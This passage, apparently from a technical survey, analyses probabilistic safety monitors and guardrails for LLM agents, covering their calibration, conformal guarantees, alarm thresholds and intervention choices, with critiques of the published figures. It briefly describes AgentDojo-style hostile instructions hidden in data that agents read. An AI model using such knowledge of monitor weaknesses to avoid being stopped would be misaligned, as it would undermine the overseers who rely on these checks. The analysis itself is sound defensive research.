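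The risk is plausibly higher with another vehicle in the way, but this does not show that either number is right. To check the numbers, Wang and colleagues would have to continue many runs from each state and count the collisions. Their paper reports no such counts, and its appendix contains only the proof of the sampling guarantee. They learned each chain from 30 traces. Even if all 30 had passed through one of these states, an observed frequency near 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, almost twice the difference between the two forecasts.

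The household tests would allow a simple check with a real language-model agent. Without a guardrail, the agent reached an unsafe state in 40.63% of runs, so if ProbGuard's forecasts are calibrated, those made at the start of these runs should average close to 41%. Wang and colleagues do not report this average, but they have released their code and learned chains, which would make it easier for others to compute.

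A Markov chain's one-step forecasts match its training data almost automatically because, apart from smoothing, they are the observed frequencies. A meaningful test of calibration therefore needs new runs and a longer horizon, over which errors from the Markov assumption can build up. Dhodapkar and Pishori set aside 72 complete runs, so they could have counted how often a violation followed within five steps of MILD and compared the result with the forecast of 46.3%, but they report detection rates instead.

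### SafetyDrift against the base rates

SafetyDrift's monitor raised an alarm in 94.7% of the test runs with a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model judging each step separately raised an alarm in 52.6% of the runs with a violation and 38.2% of the safe ones. Dhodapkar and Pishori argue that chance cannot explain the difference in detection, because the 95% confidence interval for their monitor starts at 83%, while the interval for the best language-model judge ends at 72%.

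The paper does not compare the monitor with a rule that uses only the task type and flags every communication and data-handling run. The table gives the counts needed to judge such a rule. Its test columns are calculated from the paper's 80/20 split and the known totals.

| Task type | Violations, all runs | Safe, all runs | Violations, test | Safe, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
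| Data handling | 80 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Administration and debugging | 6 | 151 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 186 | 171 | 38 | 34 |

On the test runs, the rule matches the monitor exactly. Both catch 36 of 38 violations and raise 4 false alarms in 34 safe runs. The rule does about as well over all 357 runs, catching 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and raising 20 false alarms in 171 safe runs (11.7%).

The monitor therefore probably flagged the same runs as the rule, although a different set of alarms could produce the same totals. A list of the alarms by run would show whether it did. If the runs were the same, the detection results show that some kinds of task are much riskier than others, but they provide no evidence that following the agent's steps improves the forecast.

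Over all 357 runs, forecasting the overall rate of 52.1% every time gives a Brier score of 0.250. Forecasting each task type's own rate gives 0.061, so the task type alone removes about three quarters of the uncertainty. The forecast looks slightly better than it is because the same runs were used to set the rates and to test them.

Nearly three quarters of the remaining 0.061 comes from data handling, so a chain that follows the agent's steps could help most by separating safe data-handling runs from unsafe ones. The test set has only four safe data-handling runs, so one false alarm changes the false-alarm rate for data handling by 25 percentage points. Repeating the test with different splits would use all 20 safe data-handling runs.

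The comparison with the language-model judge was also uneven, because the monitor used the task type and, through its matrices, the violation rate for each type, while the judge was not given these rates. A fairer test would include them in the judge's prompt.

The baseline does not explain all of the results. Task type is a useful predictor, at least in an environment where the rates stay the same, and a guardrail can use it before the agent starts. The measured warning times also remain valid, with most warnings coming two to seven steps before the labelled violation. A rule based on task type could raise the alarm even earlier, at step one, but it would interrupt the agent before it had done any work. Dhodapkar and Pishori say that their monitor raises the alarm when the run reaches MILD, so the chain may help to choose when to step in.

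This benefit is uncertain for data handling, where the forecasts are between 56% and 67% from every state. Dhodapkar and Pishori find that thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 work best, and at those thresholds the alarm would sound at the first step. For communication tasks, a simple alternative would be to raise the alarm when the agent first opens sensitive data. Only a comparison with a rule like that would show whether the chain's timing is worth having.

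### Correcting the probabilities

If a forecaster separates risky runs from safe ones but its probabilities are wrong, a designer can correct the probabilities afterwards using labelled runs that were not used to train the forecaster.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a and b:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × x + b)))

where x can be the log-odds of the original forecast p, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a forecaster is overconfident and the best fit is a = 0.5 and b = 0. A forecast of 90% then becomes 75%, and a forecast of 10% becomes 25%.

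Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It orders groups of predictions by score and averages the observed violation rates of neighbouring groups when those rates are in the wrong order. If three equally large groups with scores of 20%, 40% and 60% have observed rates of 10%, 30% and 20%, it keeps 10% for the first group and assigns 25% to the other two. It can correct any miscalibration that preserves the order of risk, but it needs more data than Platt scaling because it is more flexible and can more easily fit chance patterns.

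When a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, and isotonic regression can only create ties, so neither method helps a forecaster distinguish runs it previously confused. In the invented example, correcting the three forecasts lowers the Brier score from 0.1425 to 0.1265 and leaves resolution unchanged.

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, test both methods on a guardrail that inspects an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. A logistic regression estimates the probability that the plan is unsafe from nine features, such as the number of steps, the cost and whether any step is irreversible. This is a judgement of a written plan and not a forecast of what the agent will do next, but the correction works in the same way. Hossain and colleagues fitted it on 60 synthetic plans and tested it on 128 others:

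| Method | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

Platt scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5. Hossain and colleagues chose it partly because they say it has the lowest calibration error, but isotonic regression does slightly better on both measures in their results. Their other reason, that 60 plans are a small sample for isotonic regression, is stronger.

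However, the size of the improvement is doubtful. With 128 plans in 15 bins, each bin holds about nine plans if the scores are evenly spread. A perfectly calibrated scorer would then have an ECE of about 0.11 by chance alone. An ECE of 0.013 is possible only if the scores cluster in a few bins or near 0 and 1.

The guardrail's detection results do not fit such a low error. Of the 128 test plans, 103 were unsafe, and a version that used only the corrected score with a threshold of 0.70 caught 39 of them. The other 64 unsafe plans must have scored below 0.70, so each adds at least 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. These plans alone bring the Brier score to at least

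64 × 0.09 / 128 = 0.045

which is already above the reported 0.041. The two sets of results may come from different versions of the scorer, as Hossain and colleagues retrained it after removing a duplicate feature.

They also argue that the score is useful in NEXUS because it is well calibrated. NEXUS uses the score to decide whether to block a plan with one critical rule violation or ask the user to confirm it. Adding the score raised the share of plans that received the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%. But Platt scaling keeps the plans in the same order, so the uncorrected score with a suitably adjusted threshold would have produced the same decisions and the same gain. The gain therefore shows only that the score ranks plans well.

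### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control chooses a score threshold that keeps the average risk below a target. It leaves the scores unchanged, and they need not be probabilities. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the method to complete runs of agents that retrieve documents and call tools.

Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and noisy-or combines them into a score S for the run. The guardrail accepts the run if S is at most λ and otherwise intervenes. To choose λ, a designer takes n past runs and checks whether each one failed. The loss for run i is

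L_i(λ) = 1 if the run failed and S_i ≤ λ, and 0 otherwise

and the designer picks the largest λ for which

(1 + Σ L_i(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With 99 past runs and a target of 8%, the rule may accept up to seven of the failed runs, since (1 + 7)/100 = 0.08. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the next run fails. It also sets a minimum sample size, because even with no accepted failures, 1/(n + 1) must not exceed α. A target of 1% needs at least 99 runs, and a target of 0.1% needs 999.

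The probability that the guardrail accepts the next run and that run fails is then at most α. This assumes that the past runs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. But if the agent gets a new prompt, or users start to ask for different tasks, the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

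The limit covers the share of all runs that are accepted and fail. It does not cover the failure rate among accepted runs, which can be much higher. Opoku and Banahene's last test shows the difference. A program retrieves passages from SQuAD, a public set of reading questions, sometimes calls a counting tool, and then answers or hands over. It makes no calls to a commercial language model. Halfway through, retrieval becomes less reliable and more tasks need the tool. The results for the harder half, with a target of 8%, were:

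| Rule | Runs accepted that failed | Runs with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% |
| ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% | 86.4% |

ToolChain-CRC met its target of 8%, but it accepted only 13.6% of the runs. Accepted runs that failed made up 5.5% of all runs, so about 40% of the runs it accepted were failures, which is far more than a reader might expect from an 8% target. With the other rule, 81% of accepted runs were failures. Accepted runs that succeeded made up 8.1% of all runs under both rules, so ToolChain-CRC's extra interventions all fell on runs that failed, which is a good result for its scores.

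The same test shows what happens without exchangeability. A rule that used the whole run's score but made no adjustment for the change let through failures in 22.9% of runs, nearly three times the target. ToolChain-CRC adjusts by giving more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. Its guarantee then becomes approximate:

risk ≤ α + L × D

where D is the distance between the current runs and the weighted past runs, and L limits how fast the risk can change with that distance. Neither is known, so Opoku and Banahene estimate them. In a separate stress test, the estimated margin for drift and sampling error had a median of 67.5 percentage points. Added to a target of 8%, it allows a risk of about 76%, which is hardly a guarantee. The observed risk was only 0.3%, because the guardrail intervened in 97.7% of runs.

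An average can also hide large differences between groups. If half the tasks never fail and failures get past the guardrail in 16% of the rest, the overall risk is 8%. If only 3% of runs would fail without a guardrail, one with a target of 8% can accept every run and still meet its target.

ToolChain-CRC counts a run as harmless whenever the guardrail intervenes, even if the agent has already committed an irreversible violation, such as emailing customer records. Irreversible violations therefore need a different loss. A designer could set the loss to 1 if a violation happens before the first alarm and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only delay the alarm, so this loss never falls as λ rises, and the method's guarantee still applies. This would require complete past runs with the time of each violation recorded.

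Calibrating whole runs avoids a problem that arises when each step has its own guarantee. If each of K steps has an error probability of at most α, the probability of at least one error can be as high as K × α. For eight steps at 10% each, that is 80%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the limit for each step to α/K, which is 1.25% here, but the guardrail must then intervene far more often.

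Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies this problem for systems whose parts are already trained and calibrated. In the test system, a language model classifies network traffic and a second classifier names the type of attack. Each step outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. Li used a Bonferroni correction with a target of 90% for the two steps together, and both sets contained the true label in 92.7% of cases on average.

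The correction is stricter than necessary if the two steps tend to fail on the same inputs. For two steps, the exact probability of an error is

P(error at either step) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂

where p₁₂ is the probability that both fail. Li tried two ways of using this overlap. Measuring directly how often at least one step failed, which requires access to both steps at once, gave a limit 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni when he had enough labelled examples, but a looser one when he had too few. A limit that combined each step's own guarantee with a bound on p₁₂ was only 0.6% tighter on average. With three or more steps, the failure rates of single steps and pairs no longer determine the overall risk.

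Li also moved classifiers calibrated on one data set to traffic from another. The label sets then missed the true label every time, even where the classifier's top choice was right 78% of the time. Almost all the sets were empty because no label met the old threshold. A monitoring team could at least notice the empty sets without knowing the true labels. Li's experiments concern label accuracy, not policy violations, but a guardrail with a fixed conformal threshold also relies on new traffic resembling the calibration data.

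In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound the gap between a safety classifier's true Brier score and its score on the training examples. They adapt the classifier with a very small update and compress the update to a few bits. A classifier whose update takes fewer bits to describe can have memorised less of its training data, so its true score must be closer to its training score. For one eight-billion-parameter model, they reduce the update from 576 bits to 80. With 10,000 training examples, this lowers the bound from about 14 percentage points to about 6, with 95% confidence.

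Such a limit on the Brier score also limits the calibration term, which can never be larger than the score because resolution never exceeds uncertainty. But the limit is loose, since a Brier score of 0.04 is compatible with a typical calibration gap of √0.04, or 20 percentage points. Lamb and colleagues assume independent examples from an unchanging system, and their classifiers judge finished responses. Their method could in principle certify a forecaster of later violations, but the forecasts would have to come from separate runs to be independent.

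### Outcomes that the guardrail prevents

All of these checks require the outcome that followed each forecast, but a guardrail that stops risky runs prevents us from observing the outcomes that matter most. Suppose a guardrail handles 1,000 runs. It lets 900 of them continue with a forecast violation probability of 2% and stops the other 100 because their forecast is 50%. We can check the 2% forecasts against the records, but the records would be the same whether 5 or 95 of the stopped runs would have ended in a violation.

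If the guardrail warns the agent instead of stopping it, the run continues, but the warning changes the outcome. Suppose the forecaster gives each of 100 agents a 50% chance of violating the policy, and 50 of them would do so without a warning. If the warning prevents 40 of these violations, the records will contain ten violations after 100 forecasts of 50%. The forecasts will look five times too high, although they were right for agents that receive no warning. Retraining the forecaster on these records will lower its forecasts for similar situations. They may then fall below the threshold, and the guardrail would stop issuing the warnings that prevented most of the violations.

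Running the forecaster without letting it intervene solves this problem. It records a probability at every step, and the run continues to its natural end. Letting the run continue does no harm in a simulated environment. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their monitor on recorded runs of this kind, so their data would allow a proper calibration check.

Letting a real agent continue after an alarm could cause the violation the guardrail is meant to prevent. A team can instead stop the real run and continue a copy of it in an isolated environment. If it can continue only some of the flagged runs, it should choose them at random, because picking the ones that look least dangerous would bias the result. If it continues 20 of the 100 flagged runs, each represents five. If ten of the 20 end in a violation, the estimated violation rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

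Incomplete records from a guardrail can still be used to evaluate a stricter threshold, provided the runs remain exchangeable. In ToolChain-CRC, the loss at a threshold depends only on the outcomes of runs that score at or below it. A guardrail in use accepts all runs up to its current threshold, so their outcomes can be observed. The records can't be used to evaluate a looser threshold, because the guardrail stopped the additional runs that a looser threshold would accept.

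### Rare violations

A well-behaved agent may violate its policy in fewer than one run in a hundred, and checking forecasts that low takes a lot of data. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of no violations in 300 runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 runs without a violation show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, which isn't enough to tell whether a forecast of 0.5% or one of 0.01% is closer to the true rate.

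| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed (95% confidence) | Runs needed to expect ten violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100,000 |

The last column matters for calibration because measuring a frequency requires some violations to count. Even with ten violations, the estimated rate is typically off by about a third. These numbers apply to each group of forecasts separately, so to check the forecasts near 0.1%, a designer needs thousands of runs that received such a forecast.

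SafetyDrift's low forecasts are based on little data. Dhodapkar and Pishori put the probability of a violation within five steps below 5% from every state in system administration. Four of the 90 system administration runs contained a violation. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per run is about 2% to 11%, so the data do not establish that even the overall rate is below 5%.

Testers can collect violations faster by choosing tasks that provoke them, but this changes what the probabilities mean. In NEXUS's test set, 80% of the plans were unsafe. Suppose that only 1% are unsafe in normal use, and that safe and unsafe plans otherwise look the same in both settings. The correction works on odds, which are p/(1 − p):

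odds in use = odds in the test × (0.01/0.99) / (0.80/0.20)

A plan with a perfectly calibrated score of 75% in the test has odds of 3 of being unsafe. In use, its odds would be 0.0076, a probability of about 0.8%. A guardrail that kept its old threshold of 0.75 would classify that plan as probably unsafe, and would be wrong about more than 99% of such plans.

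## Setting the threshold and choosing the intervention

A 3% chance of a violation can justify interrupting an agent if the violation would expose thousands of customers' records, but probably not if it would leave a file in the wrong folder. A threshold therefore has to reflect costs. Let C be the cost of intervening, L the loss from a violation, and r the share of that loss that the intervention averts on average. If the violation probability is p, the expected cost is

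- pL if the guardrail does nothing
- C + p(1 − r)L if it intervenes

Intervening is cheaper when

p > C / (rL)

Suppose a warning causes delay and lost work worth 1 unit, a leak causes a loss of 50 units, and warnings avert 65% of that loss. The threshold is then 1/(0.65 × 50), or about 3%. The table shows the threshold for different losses and levels of intervention effectiveness, with C = 1.

| Loss from a violation | r = 0.65 | r = 0.2 |
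|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | Never intervene |
| 10 | 15% | 50% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.5% |

A less effective intervention needs a higher threshold. If rL is less than C, intervening is not worthwhile even when a violation is certain.

The formula assumes that every intervention costs C. Halting a run that was going to end badly may cost nothing, because there was no useful result to lose. If a cost D falls only on runs that would have stayed safe, the guardrail should intervene when prL > (1 − p)D, which gives

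p > D / (rL + D)

With D = 1, the threshold in the example is 3.0% instead of 3.1%, so the difference matters only when thresholds are high.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a rule of this form for task failures. They measure the share r of failing runs that an intervention rescues and the share d of successful runs that it ruins. Intervening raises the success rate only if the agent's failure rate without it exceeds d/(r + d). A designer can use this rule to decide whether to switch the guardrail on. Setting a threshold for individual alarms would require measuring r and d among runs with similar forecasts.

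In a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervening raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. The estimate of d is very uncertain because so few runs succeeded without help. The published figures are consistent with 150 runs, of which 16 succeeded without help and 9 of those 16 failed with the intervention. Those counts give a 95% confidence interval for d of 33% to 77%. On the full set of 202 tasks, the same agent's success rate rose by 1.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the intervention.

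If r and d stayed the same but each failure were a violation as bad as 50 failed tasks, the break-even point would fall to 0.56/(0.12 × 50 + 0.56), or 8.5%.

### Thresholds in published tests

With r = 0.65, a threshold of t is right when a violation is 1/(0.65t) times as bad as an intervention. The table gives this ratio for thresholds from published tests.

| Test | Threshold | Predicted event | Implied ratio of L to C |
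|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard, household | 0.1 to 0.7 | Violation at any later time | 15 to 2.2 |
| ProbGuard, driving | 0.3 to 0.7 | Violation at any later time | 5.1 to 2.2 |
| SafetyDrift | 0.4 to 0.5 | Violation within a few steps | 3.8 to 3.1 |
| Vasudev and colleagues | 0.6 | Task failure | 2.6 |

SafePred's threshold of 0.7 is not comparable, because its score measures severity.

These ratios are low for serious violations. A leak of customer records would usually cost a company far more than 15 times as much as one unnecessary warning. The developers mostly chose thresholds from detection and false alarm rates. Dhodapkar and Pishori favour 0.4 to 0.5 because their monitor then catches more than 90% of violations with a false alarm rate below 15%. They call the threshold a policy decision and recommend a lower one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant, but they do not say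 how to calculate either threshold.

A threshold of 3% also requires forecasts near 3% to be accurate, and those from current forecasters may not be. Vasudev and colleagues corrected their failure predictor with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a fitted constant. The predictor's expected calibration error was still 13 to 15 percentage points, depending on the agent.

ProbGuard has a similar problem when data are scarce, because smoothing alone can push a forecast above a 3% threshold. In an example by Wang and Sun, the rule forbids running a microwave with a fork inside. The chain gives a violation probability of 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. A 5% threshold would trigger an intervention when the agent puts the fork in, but a 3% threshold would interrupt every run before the agent had done anything.

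Adjusting the threshold does not help much if the intervention does harm. Vasudev and colleagues tested six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 with the language model Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The agent answered 57% of the questions correctly without interventions and between 43% and 54% with them. Accuracy was highest at a threshold of 0.7 and lowest at 0.5, but each setting appears to have been run only once, on 100 questions. If so, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, and the ranking of the thresholds is mostly noise.

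### ProbGuard's household test

ProbGuard's household experiment shows how much the choice of intervention matters. The agent uses GPT-4o-mini, and its tasks come from SafeAgentBench, a simulator benchmark of household hazards. Wang and Sun learned a separate Markov chain for each task and compared halting the agent with adding a warning to its prompt. The thresholds below are violation probabilities.

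| Guardrail | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| AgentSpec (reactive) | – | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.3 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, halting | 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, warning | 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With a threshold of 0.1, halting prevented 94% of the unsafe runs, and warning prevented 65%. Both versions use the same forecasts, so they should raise their first alarm in the same situations. But halting then ends the run, so a violation can occur only if the forecast does not cross the threshold in time. Halting also ends runs that would have turned out well, and the agent completed only 10.42% of tasks.

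The warning describes the current abstract state and explains why the risk is too high. The language model can then find a safer way to finish the task, which helps explain why the agent completed more than four times as many tasks with warnings as with halting. It can also ignore or misunderstand the warning. The share of unsafe runs was 11.47 percentage points higher with warnings than with halting.

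At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, halting did worse than AgentSpec on both measures. By the time the forecast is that high, some violations have already happened, and halting still prevents the agent from finishing many tasks. AgentSpec, which applies its rules to the current action, did not reduce the completion rate.

The best row depends on how many completed tasks it takes to outweigh one violation. If it takes fewer than two, AgentSpec gives the best overall result. Between about two and three, ProbGuard's warning is best, and between three and four, halting is best. Above four, it would be better not to use the agent for these tasks, because even the strictest setting leads to one unsafe run for every four completed tasks.

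This calculation applies only to a benchmark full of hazards, where completing a task is not always desirable. An agent that follows an instruction to heat a fork in the microwave completes its task and breaks the rule. Wang and Sun count such a run as both a completion and a violation, so their results do not show how many tasks the agent completed safely.

### ProbGuard's driving test

In the driving experiment, Apollo controls the car without a language model. Wang and Sun used seven scenarios in which the car breaks a traffic law or collides, and measured how long before the violation the alarm came.

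| Scenario | Rule | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law 38 | 15.84 s | 1.00 s | No alarm |
| 2 | Law 51 | 15.16 s | 0.01 s | No alarm |
| 3 | No collision | 23.87 s | 1.76 s | 0.35 s |
| 4 | Law 51 | 21.07 s | 6.04 s | No alarm |
| 5 | Law 51 | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | No alarm |
| 6 | No collision | 38.66 s | 23.02 s | No alarm |
| 7 | Law 53 | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | No alarm |

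At a threshold of 0.5, ProbGuard raised an alarm before every violation. In four scenarios, however, the alarm came less than two seconds before the violation, and a car braking hard from 50 km/h needs about two seconds to stop.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also report false alarm rates on safe drives. The rate rises from 0% to 75% to 100% as the required probability of staying safe rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, which is equivalent to lowering the violation threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3. The 2026 version handles deadlines differently, so these rates may not match the warning times from the earlier version exactly.

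The full results are much less impressive than the warning times alone. At a threshold of 0.3, the alarm sounds on every drive, so it sounds before every violation. At 0.7 there are no false alarms, but the guardrail misses six of the seven violations. At 0.5 it catches all seven but also raises an alarm on three quarters of safe drives, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by only 1/0.75, or 1.33.

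Safe runs alone cannot show that the forecasts are too high, though a high false alarm rate may suggest it. Suppose two forecasters each give 100 runs a violation probability of 60%, and the threshold is 50%.

| Forecaster | Runs with a violation | Safe runs | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 60 | 40 | 100% |
| Overconfident | 5 | 95 | 100% |

Both forecasters raise an alarm in every safe run, although only one has accurate probabilities. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know how many of the runs with a 60% forecast ended in a violation. Adding Wang and Sun's seven scenarios would not supply this number, because they were chosen for containing violations. A false alarm rate of 0% does not establish calibration either, because a forecaster that always predicted 1% would achieve it at any of these thresholds.

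### Rare violations

When violations are rare, most of a guardrail's alarms can be false even if its detection and false alarm rates are good. Suppose SafetyDrift's monitor keeps its detection rate of 94.7% and its false alarm rate of 11.8%, but only 1% of runs contain a violation, rather than more than half, as in its test. Among 10,000 runs, the monitor catches about 95 of the 100 violations and raises 1,168 false alarms in the 9,900 safe runs, so only 7.5% of its alarms are correct.

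| Runs with a violation | Alarms per 10,000 runs | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 53%, as in the test | 5,555 | 90% |
| 10% | 2,009 | 47% |
| 1% | 1,263 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,188 | 0.8% |

A guardrail can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. With the costs from the start of this section, an average alarm at 1% prevalence averts 0.075 × 0.65 × 50 = 2.4 units of loss and costs 1 unit. At 0.1% prevalence, it averts only 0.26 units, so the alarms cost more than they save. The break-even prevalence is about 0.4%.

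### Repeated checks

A guardrail that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

Checks within a run usually use similar evidence, so their errors tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one false alarm is often lower than if the checks were independent. If 20 checks each had a 1% false-alarm rate and always agreed, the rate for the whole run would also be 1%. To keep the whole-run rate at or below 1% however the errors overlap, the Bonferroni correction would limit each check to 0.05%.

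*DreamGuard* avoids this calculation by setting thresholds on whole runs. For each safe run in a calibration set, it takes the highest risk score at any step. It then sorts these n maxima and uses the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the acceptable false alarm rate. With 99 safe runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest maximum. If the formula gives a position above n, DreamGuard uses the highest maximum, and the limit no longer holds. With ten safe runs, for instance, the expected false alarm rate would be 1/11, or 9%, even if the target were 5%.

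DreamGuard calculates two thresholds this way. It blocks the action if the immediate hazard score is high, and puts the run on hold if the combined score is high. Blocking has the stricter limit on false alarms.

A sequential test instead accumulates evidence during the run. *E-valuator* (2025) applies this approach to scores from a model that judges an agent's steps, with the aim of limiting false alarms in runs that will succeed. The test compares how likely the scores so far are in unsuccessful and successful runs:

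M = P(scores | unsuccessful run) / P(scores | successful run)

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that raising an alarm when M ≥ 1/α keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, however many times the guardrail checks. For a 5% limit, the alarm sounds when M reaches 20.

Suppose each score is either high or low, and the scores are independent. In unsuccessful runs 60% of scores are high, compared with 20% in successful runs. Each high score multiplies M by 3, and each low score multiplies it by 0.5. Three high scores in a row at the start bring M from 1 to 27 and trigger the alarm. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so M stays at 1 on average. The probability that M ever reaches 20 in a successful run is therefore at most 1 in 20.

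Designers have to estimate these likelihoods from past runs, so the guarantee is only approximate. They can also choose the alarm level from calibration runs, which usually makes the test more sensitive, but the false alarm limit then holds only with high probability over the choice of calibration runs.

A limit on false alarms can give a different alarm threshold from one based on costs. Suppose 1% of runs contain a violation and M is the likelihood ratio between runs with and without one. A 5% limit on false alarms triggers an alarm at M = 20, where the odds of a violation are 20/99, or a probability of 17%. The cost-based threshold of 3.1% would trigger one at M = 3.1. With the 5% limit, the guardrail would therefore give no warning in many runs where one would be worthwhile.

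A limit on false alarms can also prevent a guardrail from ever raising an alarm. Huang and colleagues tested 48 versions of a monitor that assigns runs to a small set of risk states, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. Twenty-five of them never raised an alarm. So many successful runs reached the highest-risk state that alarms there would have exceeded the target, and the monitor had no finer score to separate those runs from failures. But on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, one version detected 83.7% of failures with a false alarm rate of 8.8%.

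Their first results looked better because of a rounding error. The threshold was supposed to lie just above a score that many runs shared, but the computer rounded it down to that score, so all those runs triggered an alarm. Markov chains with few states are prone to the same problem, since every run in a given state has exactly the same forecast.

### Choosing the intervention

The guardrail's response to an alarm is a separate choice. The main options differ in how much lead time and human attention they need, and in how they depend on whether actions can be undone.

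| Intervention | Lead time | Reversibility | Reviewer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | None, if the check comes before the action | The unfinished state must be safe | None during the run, but someone may have to finish the task |
| Warning | At least one more decision by the agent | Earlier actions remain in place | None |
| Regenerating the action | None before the action runs | An action that has already run must be undone | None |
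| Asking a person | A pause long enough for a reply | The situation must not get worse during the pause | One review for every alarm |

Halting the agent is the simplest option, but it does not always remove the danger. If a household agent has left the kitchen with the stove on, halting it leaves the stove unattended. The guardrail has to act before the agent leaves, or turn the stove off itself.

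The loss from halting a run depends on what the run would have produced. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that stops coding agents when they seem likely to fail. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, it saved 34.46% of the tokens with a false alarm rate of 13.64%. The share of delivered results that were correct rose from 18.33% to 21.59%. These percentages fit a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 32, three of which would have succeeded. Saving a third of the computing cost may justify losing three correct fixes, but computing costs are usually a minor consideration for a guardrail against violations.

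Warnings and new actions let the agent continue. Vasudev and colleagues compared a warning that arrives after the flagged action with a rollback, which undoes the action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, success fell from 57.0% to 54.7% with rollback and to 49.7% with warnings. A warning that arrives after an action cannot prevent that action from violating the policy, and rollback cannot undo a sent email. The guardrail therefore has to reject irreversible actions before they run, as SafePred does.

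A more informative warning can help one model and hurt another. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their generic warning with an explanation of the particular situation, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Almost all the harm on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course for a correct answer. Vasudev and colleagues therefore suggest not intervening that early. A guardrail against violations could use this rule only if the agent's first actions cannot do serious damage.

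When a check runs also limits what it can prevent. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) presents a guardrail that examines the updated context after each tool call, before the language model chooses its next action. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of hostile instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, the guardrail reduced successful targeted attacks from 20.82% to 0.40%. Reading such an instruction does no harm in itself, so a check after the tool call can still stop the agent from obeying it. But the check can't prevent harm done by the tool call itself, such as sending customer data to an outsider.

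Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms, but only if a late intervention still works. Suppose the violation probability is 30%, and the next step will show for certain whether a violation is coming. With C = 1, L = 50 and r = 0.65, the expected costs are

- acting now: 1 + 0.3 × 0.35 × 50 = 6.25
- waiting one step: 0.3 × (1 + 0.35 × 50) = 5.55

Waiting reduces the loss because the guardrail no longer interrupts the 70% of runs that would have been safe. But if the delay lowers r from 0.65 to 0.60, the loss from waiting rises to 6.3 and the advantage disappears. Blocking an email works as well at the last moment, so the guardrail can wait until the agent tries to send it. A warning meant to make the agent change its plan may need to come several steps earlier. SafetyDrift's average lead of 3.7 steps would be enough in many runs.

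Asking a person can be as safe as halting and still give the agent a chance to finish the task, but it takes up the reviewer's attention. At 1% prevalence, SafetyDrift's rates would produce 1,263 alarms per 10,000 runs. Reviewing each alarm for five minutes would take 105 hours and find 95 violations. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) notes that repeated false warnings can make people trust a monitor less and become less willing to respond. If reviewers start approving half of the dangerous actions without reading them, r falls by half and the cost-based threshold doubles.

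The same paper proposes training a classifier to find likely false alarms, so that reviewers need not check every alarm. Its training data are runs that the monitor confidently accepted as safe, so it needs no new human labels. But the monitor accepted those runs and flagged the false alarms, so the two groups may differ. The classifier could also dismiss real violations, so reviewers would still need to check some of the alarms it dismisses.

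## Testing whether forecasts make the agent safer

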